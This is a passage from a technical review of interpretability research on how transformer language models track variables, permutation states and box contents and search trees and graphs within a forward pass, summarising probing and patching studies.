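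The answer "pie" could also mean that the patched state already contained the value. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second list with "cod", which does not occur in the original. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to refer to. When they patched one layer later, it answered "cod". In Gemma 2 2B, the last token therefore switches from holding the pointer to holding the value within a single layer. A jump in probe accuracy at that layer would show when the value arrives at the last token, but not when the model selected it.

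### When a probe finds the answer early

At least one study finds that the value appears earlier. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested 16 pretrained models on short Python programs with single-digit answers. They trained linear probes to read the answer from the last token at each layer. They also copied that token's state into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, probing first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before the first layer at which both methods succeeded.

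Chen, Guo and colleagues interpret the gap as time the model needs to turn an answer into a usable form. Pointers could instead explain part of it. Once the program is gone, a pointer has nothing to refer to, just as in the test with "cod", so the second method would fail until the state contained the value itself. The model might have been able to use the same state with the program in view. The early success of the probes is also less certain, because a probe gets a new chance to guess the digit at every layer. The main findings held when the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row, but neighbouring layers are similar, so lucky guesses may repeat across them.

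Their programs also suggest that passing a value along is easier than changing it on the way. In 71% of programs that passed a digit unchanged through functions or containers, both methods found the answer in the same layer and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then answered correctly. The same happened in 26% of programs that also involved calculations or choices at each function call. In the first group, more levels of passing reduced success only moderately.

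There is less evidence on whether pretrained models use pointers to follow several assignments in a row. Zhao and Du (2026) argue in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that models learn to attend to the previous link in a chain before they learn to fetch the final value directly. They examined Pythia 1.4B at three points in its training. On chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", the model attended to the previous link at all three, but on chains such as a=42, b=a, this pattern developed later and was weaker. Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether it copies a pointer or a value.

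Pointers could also explain some failed probes in arithmetic, but only if another position holds the result. A model can point to the 8 in b=8 because the prompt contains it, but it has to compute a running sum before it can point to one. If Qwen2.5-72B did compute Yu's missing values at earlier lines, its last token may have held only a pointer to them. Researchers can look for the pointer by training a probe to predict the line that holds the value, rather than the value itself. The correct line is harder to define if a later operation changes what a variable or box contains. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still found positional information at the last token of CodeLlama 13B when an instruction had added a second object to a box.

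## Tracking a state that changes

Tracking a state that changes at each step is harder than copying a digit unchanged along a chain of assignments, because the result depends on every step so far. Li and colleagues studied this by having a model read a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and give the resulting order. They described four algorithms a transformer might use and worked out what probes and patching would show for each.

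### Eight swaps in a row or in pairs

Suppose five objects, A to E, start in places 1 to 5, and eight swaps each exchange the contents of two places:

| Swap | Places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | BCAED |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | DCAEB |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | DEACB |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | DECAB |
| 7 | 1 and 2 | EDCAB |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | EDBAC |

The first swap gives BACDE directly. Each of the other seven acts on the order left by the swap before it, so this method takes seven compositions in a row. (A composition merges two successive rearrangements into one.)

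A model could also merge swaps without knowing which objects are where. Swaps 3 and 4 would turn ABCDE into DBCEA. As a rule about places, this is 42351: place 1 gets the object from place 4, places 2 and 3 keep theirs, place 4 gets the object from place 5, and place 5 gets the one from place 1. The rule is the same whatever swaps 1 and 2 have done. A model could therefore merge all four pairs at once and then merge the results:

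| Round | Rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 23145; swaps 3–4: 42351; swaps 5–6: 14235; swaps 7–8: 21543 |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 43152; swaps 5–8: 41532 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 54213 |

In round 3, the rule 41532 picks out the fourth, first, fifth, third and second digits of 43152, which gives 54213. Applying 54213 to ABCDE gives EDBAC, as before. This method still takes seven compositions, but they fit into three rounds.

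This method is an *associative scan*. It works because composing rearrangements is associative, so (xy)z and x(yz) have the same effect. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods. Both take k − 1 compositions to combine k rearrangements. A recurrent network can do these one at a time, and a multilayer network can arrange them in log2(k) layers. The researchers constructed both solutions by hand and did not show that training a multilayer network would find the scan.

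The scan also skips some states. The orders after one, two and four swaps appear along the way, but those after three, five, six and seven never do.

### Predictions for probes and patching

In Li and colleagues' task, the model outputs the state after every rearrangement, so it must compute the result so far at each position. Let a(t) be the t-th rearrangement, s(t) the combined effect of the first t, and h(t, l) the content of the hidden state at position t after layer l. Before the first layer, h(t, 0) = a(t). The expression x · y means x followed by y.

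The *sequential algorithm* waits until the previous position has its state, then adds one rearrangement:

h(t, l) = h(t − 1, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1) in layer l = t − 1

In all other layers, the position's contents do not change. Position 2 therefore holds its state after layer 1, position 3 after layer 2, and so on.

The *associative scan* joins the stretch of rearrangements that a position already covers to the stretch just before it:

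h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l − 1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1) if t is greater than 2^(l − 1)

The stretch of swaps that a position covers doubles in every layer. In the example, position 8 covers swaps 7 and 8 after layer 1, swaps 5 to 8 after layer 2, and all eight after layer 3. In the first two layers it holds the rules 21543 and 41532, but it never holds the order after any of the first seven swaps. A researcher who probed only the last position for those orders could easily conclude that the model was not tracking anything.

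The *constant-depth parallel algorithm* computes all the states together:

h(t, l) = s(t) for every t, from some fixed layer P onwards

This is possible for three objects. If they sit at the corners of a triangle, every rearrangement is a turn by zero, one or two thirds of a circle, with or without a flip. A flip reverses the direction in which other turns count, so the result depends only on whether the number of flips is odd and on the signed sum of the turns, modulo 3. The same method would solve Lin and colleagues' arithmetic chains. Rearrangements of five objects can't be decomposed this way, and theory suggests that the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

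The *parity-associative algorithm* splits the state into two parts. A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce and even otherwise. Early layers work out the parity e(t), and a scan supplies the remaining information k(t, l):

e(t) = number of odd rearrangements among the first t, modulo 2

k(t, l) = combine(k(t − 2^(l − 1), l − 1), k(t, l − 1))

Knowing the parity rules out half the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. Li and colleagues leave the "combine" step vague because different training runs seem to represent the remaining information differently.

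For the patching test, the clean and corrupted sequences differ only in the first rearrangement, and the researchers patch all positions up to some point after a given layer. The clean answer returns only if these positions include the one that the first rearrangement's influence has reached. These are the predictions for a sequence of 64 steps, a length at which the scan's numbers come out evenly:

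| Algorithm | States readable after layer l | Positions to copy after layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | l + 1 | l + 1 |
| Constant-depth | all 64 from layer P | 1 before layer P, then all 64 |
| Associative scan | 2^l | 2^l |
| Parity-associative | 2^l, but parity for all 64 after a few layers | 2^l if the two answers have the same parity, otherwise all 64 once the model has computed parity |

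After five layers, a probe should read 6 of the 64 states in a sequential model and 32 in a model that uses a scan.

### What the trained models learned

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on 90% of them. Some models were pretrained on ordinary text, while others started from random weights. In all of them, the share of states a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. Patching gave results consistent with the probes, and each model's results resembled either the plain scan or the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm, or of the constant-depth one, even with three objects.

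Limited model depth helps explain the absence of step-by-step processing. Most of the experiments used a 12-layer Pythia model, which could reach only the first 13 states if it performed one composition per layer. A model cannot learn 100-step sequences that way, so the result does not show how it would process five steps. The training data also gave the correct state at every position, so all the states had to become readable by the last layer, and only the order in which they became readable is informative.

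Li and colleagues stress that a model using an algorithm must show the matching pattern, but that showing the pattern does not prove the model uses the algorithm. Attention in the scan models offers some further support, since the strongest connections formed a tree in which later layers attended further back, although the tree had extra and crossing branches. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap because the model answers at every position.

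*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found that small transformers can track many more steps than they have layers. The task used only the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, so parity could not help, and training again supplied the correct state at every position. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked the state correctly for about 8, 30 and 110 steps. One composition per layer would give 3, 5 and 9 steps, and a scan that merges two stretches at a time would give 4, 16 and 256. The two smaller models exceeded the limit for merging in pairs, so some of their layers must merge more than two stretches at once. The 8-layer model could not have scored much above 110, because the longest inputs had 128 steps.

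### Parity first or a plain scan

The two kinds of model differ most clearly in their early layers. In parity-associative models for three objects, probes at around the second layer gave the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if only the parity is known. These models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd rearrangements. The clearest such head did this at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in a plain scan model.

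In the plain scan models, a linear probe could recover parity only at the final layer or not at all. Yet a linear probe could identify the state, which determines parity, from the same layers. The state probe has separate weights for each order, while the parity probe has to separate all the odd orders from the even ones with a single boundary. A linear probe can therefore fail to recover a property even when another linear probe can identify the state that determines it.

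Which algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data can switch it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the plain scan and the parity-associative algorithm, whether or not they were pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they were pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm otherwise. Model size made little difference.

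Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned by first training it on a preliminary task. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have favoured the plain scan. Another preliminary task was to predict the next "word" in generated documents, where the six rearrangements of three objects served as words and the document's topic determined which were more common. Models that started from random weights and first learned this task always learned the plain scan. Training first on documents of purely random rearrangements had no effect.

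Whether a model learns the plain scan or the parity-associative method affects how well it handles longer sequences. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the length they had trained on, and then quickly became unreliable. Plain scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and their accuracy on the state and on parity fell below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate at longer lengths than the full state did. When Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, all five learned to handle 25 steps, but only the two that had learned the plain scan could handle 50.

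### Boxes with changing contents

Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same algorithms for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues tested pretrained models on texts about seven boxes, without training them on the task. For example, an apple might start in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1. A watch is then put in Box 1, and the apple is moved there too. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

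If a model updates the whole situation as it reads, the hidden state at the last token might contain the contents of every box. For each of 100 possible objects, Tang and colleagues trained one probe to predict which box, if any, held the object, and another to predict only whether the object was in the box that the text asked about. In CodeLlama 13B, the probes for the whole situation stayed below 30% accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, where guessing would give about 12%. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers information about a box only when the question makes that box relevant.

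The 90% figure is only slightly above the roughly 86% that a probe would score by always answering "no" if objects were spread evenly over seven boxes. It is more informative that the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. With 100 candidates and at most three objects in a box, that is far better than chance.

The model could also store the state across several positions, with each box's contents at the last instruction that changed them. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box numbers in the instructions. These probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they placed there were correct. But the probes read only the last layer, whose output later tokens cannot attend to. Contents stored for later use would have to be in earlier layers, and might no longer be readable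 in the last.

In a more convincing test, Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an object had never been in a given box, was there now, or had been removed. Probes on the hidden states at the box numbers worked well for the object and box in the current instruction, but did little better than chance across all the objects and boxes mentioned so far.

The model could still apply the changes one by one at the last token. Box 1 in the example would then contain first the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally all three objects, and these contents should become readable in that order across the layers. Tang and colleagues did not find this pattern in either CodeLlama or Llama 3.1 70B when they checked texts that the models had answered correctly. Probes for earlier contents were less accurate than probes for the final contents and worked best in about the same layers.

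This alone does not rule out an associative scan, which also would not produce the earlier contents at the last token. But a scan would have to store the combined effect of several earlier instructions at some later ones, and the probes showed no sign of this.

CodeLlama also does the task poorly, which limits the findings for it. When the queried box was not empty, CodeLlama named the exact contents in 28.5% of texts with two changes to that box and in 2.4% of texts with seven. Llama 3.1 70B did considerably better, so the similar findings for that model are important.

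### A tag for removed objects

A model that does not update the boxes still has to avoid naming an object that is no longer there. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". With the instruction, CodeLlama ranked the jar lower as a next word, relative to other objects. The jar also dropped, though less, when the text asked about a box other than the one in the instruction.

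Probes could detect the jar's removal both at the word "jar" and at the box number after it. To find out which position the model uses, Tang and colleagues erased the directions the probes relied on. Erasing them at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again, but erasing them at the box number did not. The model therefore seems to mark the word "jar" with a removal tag. This tag cannot record which box the instruction refers to, because the box number comes later in the sentence.

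The tag does no harm in the original texts, because there is only one of each object and removing it from its box removes it altogether. Tang and colleagues predicted that the tag would cause mistakes in three other kinds of text, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer then brought it back.

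| Text | CodeLlama 13B: left out | Brought back | Llama 3.1 70B: left out | Brought back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The texts with two pills are the clearest evidence for the tag. A reader told to remove a hat from a box that does not contain it might reasonably assume that the writer got the box number wrong. The peach texts show that the tag is only part of the explanation, since Llama almost always handled the peach's return correctly. Its 50% repair rate is based on only about three failures.

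Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama least with the peach. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also needs to put the two instructions in the right order, and erasing the tag does not help with that.

### Why swaps and boxes differ

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models have little need to update a state because the instructions name the objects. "Move the apple to Box 1" gives the apple's location regardless of earlier moves, whereas the result of swapping the contents of places 1 and 5 depends on what those places contain.

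*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for computer programs. It sorts changes into four levels:

- setting a variable once
- overwriting it with a new value, as in x = 4
- updating it from its own value, as in x = x + 5
- copying or swapping variables, as in x = y

The boxes, which the study does not discuss, seem to belong to the second level because the last instruction that names an object determines where it is. A model can look up that instruction for each object separately and in parallel, so a text with twelve instructions may need no more sequential steps than a text with two.

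Pretrained models also do much better on the second level than on the fourth. In the same study, models with 7 billion parameters chose the correct final values from five options about 90% of the time when the programs only overwrote variables, but did no better than guessing when the programs also swapped them. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, also did well with overwriting, but fell to chance on the third and fourth levels once the programs were between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long.

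Ordinary language models so rarely get the answer right on swaps that it is hard to find out whether they use a scan. He and colleagues asked Qwen3 models which of 60 orientations an object would end up in after a series of rotations described in words. Without written steps, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. The models did equally badly on versions that do not require a long chain of dependent steps, so a shortage of layers cannot be the only reason they fail.

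Whether transformers learn to track state may depend as much on their training as on the task. The transformers that learned to track rearrangements were trained on data that gave the correct state at every position, which ordinary text rarely does. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the rearrangements into code that prints parts of the state along the way, and trained models to predict the next token. Certain recurrent networks learned the task, but transformers failed. Transformers may therefore be able to learn the scan that Li and colleagues described if conditions are favourable, but seldom learn it from ordinary text.

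Other evidence suggests that pretrained models do carry some kinds of state forward. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters count identical items. When they replaced the hidden states of the last few items with those from another sequence, the other sequence's count carried over. The same replacement in an object-tracking task carried over the other text's state. The hidden states near the end must therefore contain information about what came earlier. That information may be copies of earlier instructions rather than a finished state, however, because the replacement would carry over either.

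### Reading a missing state

The scan and the boxes both show that probes can miss intermediate values even when a model is not guessing. Yu suspected guessing when probes missed the values in the middle of arithmetic chains, but a model that uses a scan can compute the correct order of the objects without most of the earlier orders ever appearing at the last position. CodeLlama seems to combine separate facts about the objects in a box without working out what the box contained before. This method is unreliable, but Tang and colleagues could predict which texts would cause mistakes, so it is not guesswork.

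Researchers can tell such methods apart from guessing by probing for the intermediate results that the alternative method would compute. For Yu's chain, these could be the combined steps −3 and +4, which Yu did not probe for. A full search would require more probes, because a model could group the steps in many ways. A sequence of eight swaps passes through only seven intermediate orders, but it contains 27 stretches of two to seven consecutive swaps, and each stretch would need its own probe.

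## Finding a path in a tree or graph

Unlike tracking swaps or boxes, finding a path requires a model to choose a branch at each fork, and the edges that show which branch is right lie further along the branches. Brinkmann and colleagues worked out how one small transformer makes this choice within a forward pass, and several later studies of search build on their work.

Their model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on 150,000 random binary trees, in which a node has at most two children. The goal was always a leaf (a node with no children), and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It could not have memorised the trees, since the researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to arrange and number 16 nodes.

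### One edge per layer

The model works backwards from the goal, a method that Brinkmann and colleagues call *backward chaining*. A smaller tree is enough to show how. The seven-node tree from the first section has the edges 4→7, 4→2, 7→1, 2→6, 1→5 and 6→3, and the path runs from the root, node 4, to the goal, node 3. At the last position, where the model is about to give its first move, the hidden state collects these nodes:

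| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's token, and the goal to the last position | 3 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at 3 and copies its parent | 3, 6 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends at 6 and copies its parent | 3, 6, 2 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends at 2 and copies its parent | 3, 6, 2, 4 |

The chain has now reached the root, so the first move is to node 2. After writing 2, the model runs again and climbs from the goal until it reaches node 2, which gives node 6 as the next move. In general, the head in layer l adds the node that is l − 1 edges above the goal, so six layers can cover a path of up to five edges.

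Probes support the account of layer 1. Brinkmann and colleagues scored them by F1, which is 1 only if a probe finds every true case with no false positives. At the child's token, the score for the whole edge rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. At the last position, the score for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

Because the child's token now holds both ends of the edge, later heads can search for the child and copy the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these *deduction heads*. The researchers could read the roles of the first two heads from the model's weights, but the feed-forward blocks made this too complicated in later layers.

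They therefore tested the heads with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 encodes only which node is two edges above the goal, then swapping its output between any two trees with the same node in that position should not affect the model's performance. On paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance after such swaps, so it needs little other information from the heads' outputs on these paths.

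On longer paths, the account still explained most of what the first four heads do. But swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model confidently choose wrong nodes, so those heads must do something else when the goal is further away.

### Partial paths at spare positions

The model handles longer paths partly by working out pieces of them in advance. Some positions in the prompt hold no information needed later, such as the commas between edges and the parents' tokens, whose contents layer 1 has already copied. Brinkmann and colleagues call the positions that the model reuses *register tokens*. In layer 1, the head copies a node into each register. The next layers move up the tree from that node, just as they do from the goal at the last position.

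The goal comes after the edge list in the prompt, so the registers cannot use it. Each register's starting node depends mostly on its position. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list.

Suppose the path is 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9 and the goal is node 9. After layer 4, the last position has climbed three edges, to node 6, and a register that started from node 6 has climbed to node 3. The two pieces of the path meet at node 6, so in layer 5 the last position can copy the register's piece and reach node 3 in a single step. In layer 6, a register that started from node 3 could supply the rest of the path. Brinkmann and colleagues call this *path merging*.

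They trained a probe to read these partial paths from the registers after layer 4, and its F1 score was 92.82%. They took the labels from the model's attention patterns. Each head attended almost entirely to one token, so the researchers could infer which nodes it should have copied. The score confirms that the registers store those nodes, but it is not independent evidence about which partial paths the model builds.

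Patching tests whether the model uses them. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' states after layer 4 with states from another tree, at points where the current node had more than one child. The results fit those of causal scrubbing:

| Edges to the goal | Causal scrubbing of the climbing heads | Replacing the registers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Performance stays close to 100% | No effect |
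| 5 | Performance stays close to 100% | Minimal effect |
| 6 or more | The account fails for the last two heads | Clear effect |

The registers did not account for the whole prediction on long paths, however, because the model also has a way of guessing.

### Guessing from the next nodes

In this last method, which the researchers call a *one-step lookahead*, the heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to the child's token of every edge that doesn't leave the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its parent as the next move and lowers the score of its child.

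In the seven-node tree, a model at the root would ignore the edges 4→7 and 4→2. If each remaining edge adds 1 to its parent and subtracts 1 from its child, the root's children, 7 and 2, score highest at 1, nodes 1 and 6 score 0, and nodes 5 and 3 score −1. A child of the root that was a leaf would score 0, because no remaining edge includes it. The method can avoid immediate dead ends, but it can't identify which of 7 and 2 leads to the goal, because they have the same score.

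The probes' F1 score for the children of the current node rose from 0% after layer 4 to 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6.

The guess works best on very long paths, which contain few difficult choices in a tree of this size. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes. The other two nodes can form at most one wrong branch longer than one node, so avoiding leaves is enough to choose correctly at every other fork. The model's accuracy of 99.7% is therefore not evidence that it can search 13 edges ahead.

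Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but didn't alter the contributions of the registers and the children's tokens in the last two layers. The model then kept most of its performance at every path length. This suggests that they had found the positions that matter, but the experiment doesn't test what those positions contribute.

The model trained on shuffled edges, but they analysed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Early checks suggested the model uses different registers when the order changes. The order probably matters more for the registers than for the climb from the goal, because a register can attend only to edges that come before it, while the last position can attend to all of them. The task was also easier than in ordinary text, because each node had one token as a parent and another as a child.

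A model can climb from the goal to the root with fewer layers if it writes out each step, as the one-layer model of Yang, Huang and colleagues does. One of its two attention heads finds the next node. The other detects when the written path has reached the root, and then starts the path back down to the goal.

### Training graphs that require search

Going backwards through a tree never requires a choice because each node has at most one parent, but in many graphs some nodes have several. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) trained transformers on directed acyclic graphs. The model receives the edges, a start and a goal, and must give the next node on any path from the start to the goal.

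They measured difficulty by the *lookahead*, the number of steps a model must search before it can choose the right branch. A model can identify that branch by following it to the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end, so the lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. In the seven-node tree, both lengths are 3.

When the researchers generated edges at random, most graphs had a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occurred, so they built a "balanced" set in which every lookahead was equally common. For each graph, they created a path of the chosen length from start to goal and added wrong branches that were at least as long. They also put a chain of nodes before the start and added other nodes with varying numbers of edges. Without these additions, the model could have identified the start as the only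 node without a parent, or relied on every other node having exactly one parent.

The models had six layers with one head each, and the graphs had up to 41 nodes. Each model was trained on 883 million examples. The one trained on random graphs did poorly on larger lookaheads, including some, such as 5, that occasionally appeared in its training data. The one trained on the balanced set was almost perfect on all the test sets, with lookaheads of up to 20. Another model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12, also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no larger ones.

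Training on a third kind of graph, with chains radiating from the start, gave mixed results. Replacing the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" made little difference to how models learned, although these were also small models trained from scratch.

### Reconstructing the computation

Saparov and colleagues did not begin with a guess about what each head does. For each problem, they reconstructed the flow of information through the model in four steps:

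1. They changed each attention weight at the last position of the final layer, either to zero or to a large value, and marked it as important if the score of the model's answer fell enough.
2. They did the same in earlier layers, and also marked a weight as important if changing it altered the important weights in the final layer.
3. For each important weight, they replaced node numbers in the input with unused ones and erased the markers of position, one at a time. If a change altered the match between the query and the key, the model must have used that piece of information to decide where to attend.
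4. Starting from the first layer, they kept an attention step only if earlier steps could have delivered the information it used. They then removed every step that did not lead to the output.

The third step gives more detail than an ordinary probe because it identifies information that affects where the model attends. The final comparison, however, tested one particular algorithm. The researchers kept only the steps that fitted it and checked whether those steps formed an unbroken route to the output from every node on the path. They found such routes for almost all of the 2,000 problems in the trained models, but not in an untrained one.

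In this algorithm, the position for each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. A layer extends the set by adding the set of a node already in it. On the path from 1 to 9, the set for node 1 could grow as follows:

| Layer | Set that the model adds | Furthest node in the set for node 1 | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The next node | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | The set for node 2 | 3 | 2 |
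| 3 | The set for node 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | The set for node 5 | 9 | 8 |

This works because the sets for all nodes grow at the same time. To choose a move, the model has to find the child whose set contains the goal. The number of steps doubles with each layer, as in the associative scan for swaps. Backward chaining at one edge per layer would need nine layers to climb eight edges.

The trained models did not always double, and many of their merges combined smaller sets than the largest available. Always doubling would have helped little in training, since five doublings cover 32 steps and the largest lookahead was 20. This may also explain why the model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed at lookaheads not far above 12.

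Two differences in the set-up may explain why this method is more prominent here than in Brinkmann and colleagues' model. Following one edge per layer, six layers would not have been enough for most of the balanced graphs, whereas long, hard paths were rare in the 16-node trees. Saparov and colleagues also let every position attend to the whole prompt, so a node near the beginning of the list could collect edges from the end.

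### Forwards or backwards

The same algorithm can run in the other direction, with each position storing the nodes that lead to it. Saparov and colleagues checked this on 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9. In the model trained on lookaheads of up to 20, each node on the path copied mainly from the node one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3, and four steps before it in layer 4. These distances match doubling, and they interpret the pattern as a backward search from the goal.

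The model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 was less consistent, with layers 1 and 4 appearing to search backwards and layers 2 and 3 forwards. The researchers suggest that the random starting weights determine the direction. This is plausible, because both directions solve the task, but the two models also had different training data. Separating the two causes would require training several models on the same data.

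### Why larger graphs are hard to learn

A model may not learn an efficient search even if it can represent one. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that for every k ≥ 3, some k-layer transformer can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move. For six layers this is nine steps, compared with five for backward chaining at a single position. They built these weights by hand. Their proof that training succeeds covers only a two-layer model that has a fixed first layer, writes out its search and backtracks from dead ends.

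Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing size. For each size, they ran the training from 14 different sets of random starting weights, with 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task, reaching 99.5% accuracy on the training data, fell towards zero.

Making the models larger did not solve the problem. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a partial solution sooner, but a model's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to find the full solution. Models that could attend only to earlier tokens, as ordinary language models do, had the same difficulty.

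Intermediate steps helped only partly. When models had to predict the next move of a search that backtracks from dead ends, three layers were enough to learn the task on graphs of every size tested, but larger graphs remained harder. Larger models learned this task from fewer examples but used no less computation overall. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training is unlikely to produce reliable search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently.

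The choice of training graphs can also favour a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to decide which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on random graphs with 20 nodes, but almost never got the whole graph right when it was made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

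The number of layers did not cause the failure. Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can connect nodes up to 3^L steps apart. If each node's set includes nodes up to k steps away, the sets of two nodes 2k steps apart can overlap. Copying the other node's set then extends the reach by another k steps, to 3k, so the reach triples in each layer. Two layers cover nine steps, which is the distance between the ends of a ten-node chain.

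They attribute the problem to training graphs with longer distances than the model could cover. Training on these graphs favors the rule that two nodes are probably connected if both have many edges. When the researchers left such graphs out, ordinary transformers also learned the proper method. This probably does not explain the failures Saparov and colleagues found, because a model that doubled the distance it covered at each of eight layers could cover well over a hundred steps.

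### Search or shortcut in direct answers

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports another shortcut in a four-layer model that answers immediately. The model had to choose which of two candidate nodes could be reached from a starting node, on paths of three to six edges. In the training data, the correct candidate usually had fewer edges pointing to it. When Cheng and Zhang redirected one or two irrelevant edges to reverse this pattern, accuracy changed substantially. The model's hidden states also showed almost no sign of a search that advances from layer to layer.

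Other versions of the model fed their final hidden state back as input six times before answering. These were much less sensitive to the redirected edges and did better on paths of 7 to 12 edges. In one version, the answer could depend only on the six vectors fed back. Cheng and Zhang replaced one of these at a time with a vector from a graph in which they had swapped two edges to make the other candidate correct. Replacing an early vector could change the answer if the swap was near the start of the path, but if it was further along, only replacing a later vector did. This is good evidence of a forward search, although the search takes several forward passes.

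Decoded patterns alone would have been weaker evidence. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that comparison models without the supposed search mechanism could reproduce the patterns that earlier researchers took as signs of searching many branches at once.

### Search in pretrained models

Researchers looked for reasoning trees in pretrained models before they traced a full search in a small one. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the models' attention patterns rather than their hidden states. The classifiers predicted which statements in a problem were needed for the answer, and then where each one belonged in the tree. A score of 0% means a classifier did no better than with an untrained model's attention, and 100% means its predictions were perfect.

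Hou and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B short logic problems from the ProofWriter dataset, with four solved examples in the prompt. They probed the model's attention patterns for which statements were useful and where each belonged in the reasoning tree. As the number of statements per problem rose from four to 24, the score for finding the useful ones fell from 45% to 9%, and the score for their place in the tree fell from 93% to 80%. The model's own accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%, so the attention patterns omit much of what the model uses. Useful statements could be identified from the early layers, and their places in the tree from the middle layers.

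This order suggests a process in stages, but the trees in these problems had at most one level of reasoning above the given statements. Hou and colleagues tested whether the patterns mattered in only one model, a GPT-2 they had trained on tasks such as finding the third-smallest number in a list. Removing the 10% of attention heads that focused most on the size of the numbers greatly reduced its accuracy.

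In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B the facts and rules of a ProofWriter problem, followed by one statement from its proof. Linear probes on the hidden states at that statement predicted how far along the proof it came and which other statements it connected to directly. The probes did best around layer 25 and clearly outperformed controls in which the researchers removed the facts and rules, used only word counts or shuffled the labels.

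Statements further along the proof became readable in later layers, as they would if the model advanced the proof layer by layer. However, the probe for a statement's place had learned only to rank statements, so the size of its output was arbitrary, and the same pattern would appear if its outputs simply grew from layer to layer. The probe for direct connections does not have this problem, and it also found connections across larger gaps in the proof only in later layers.

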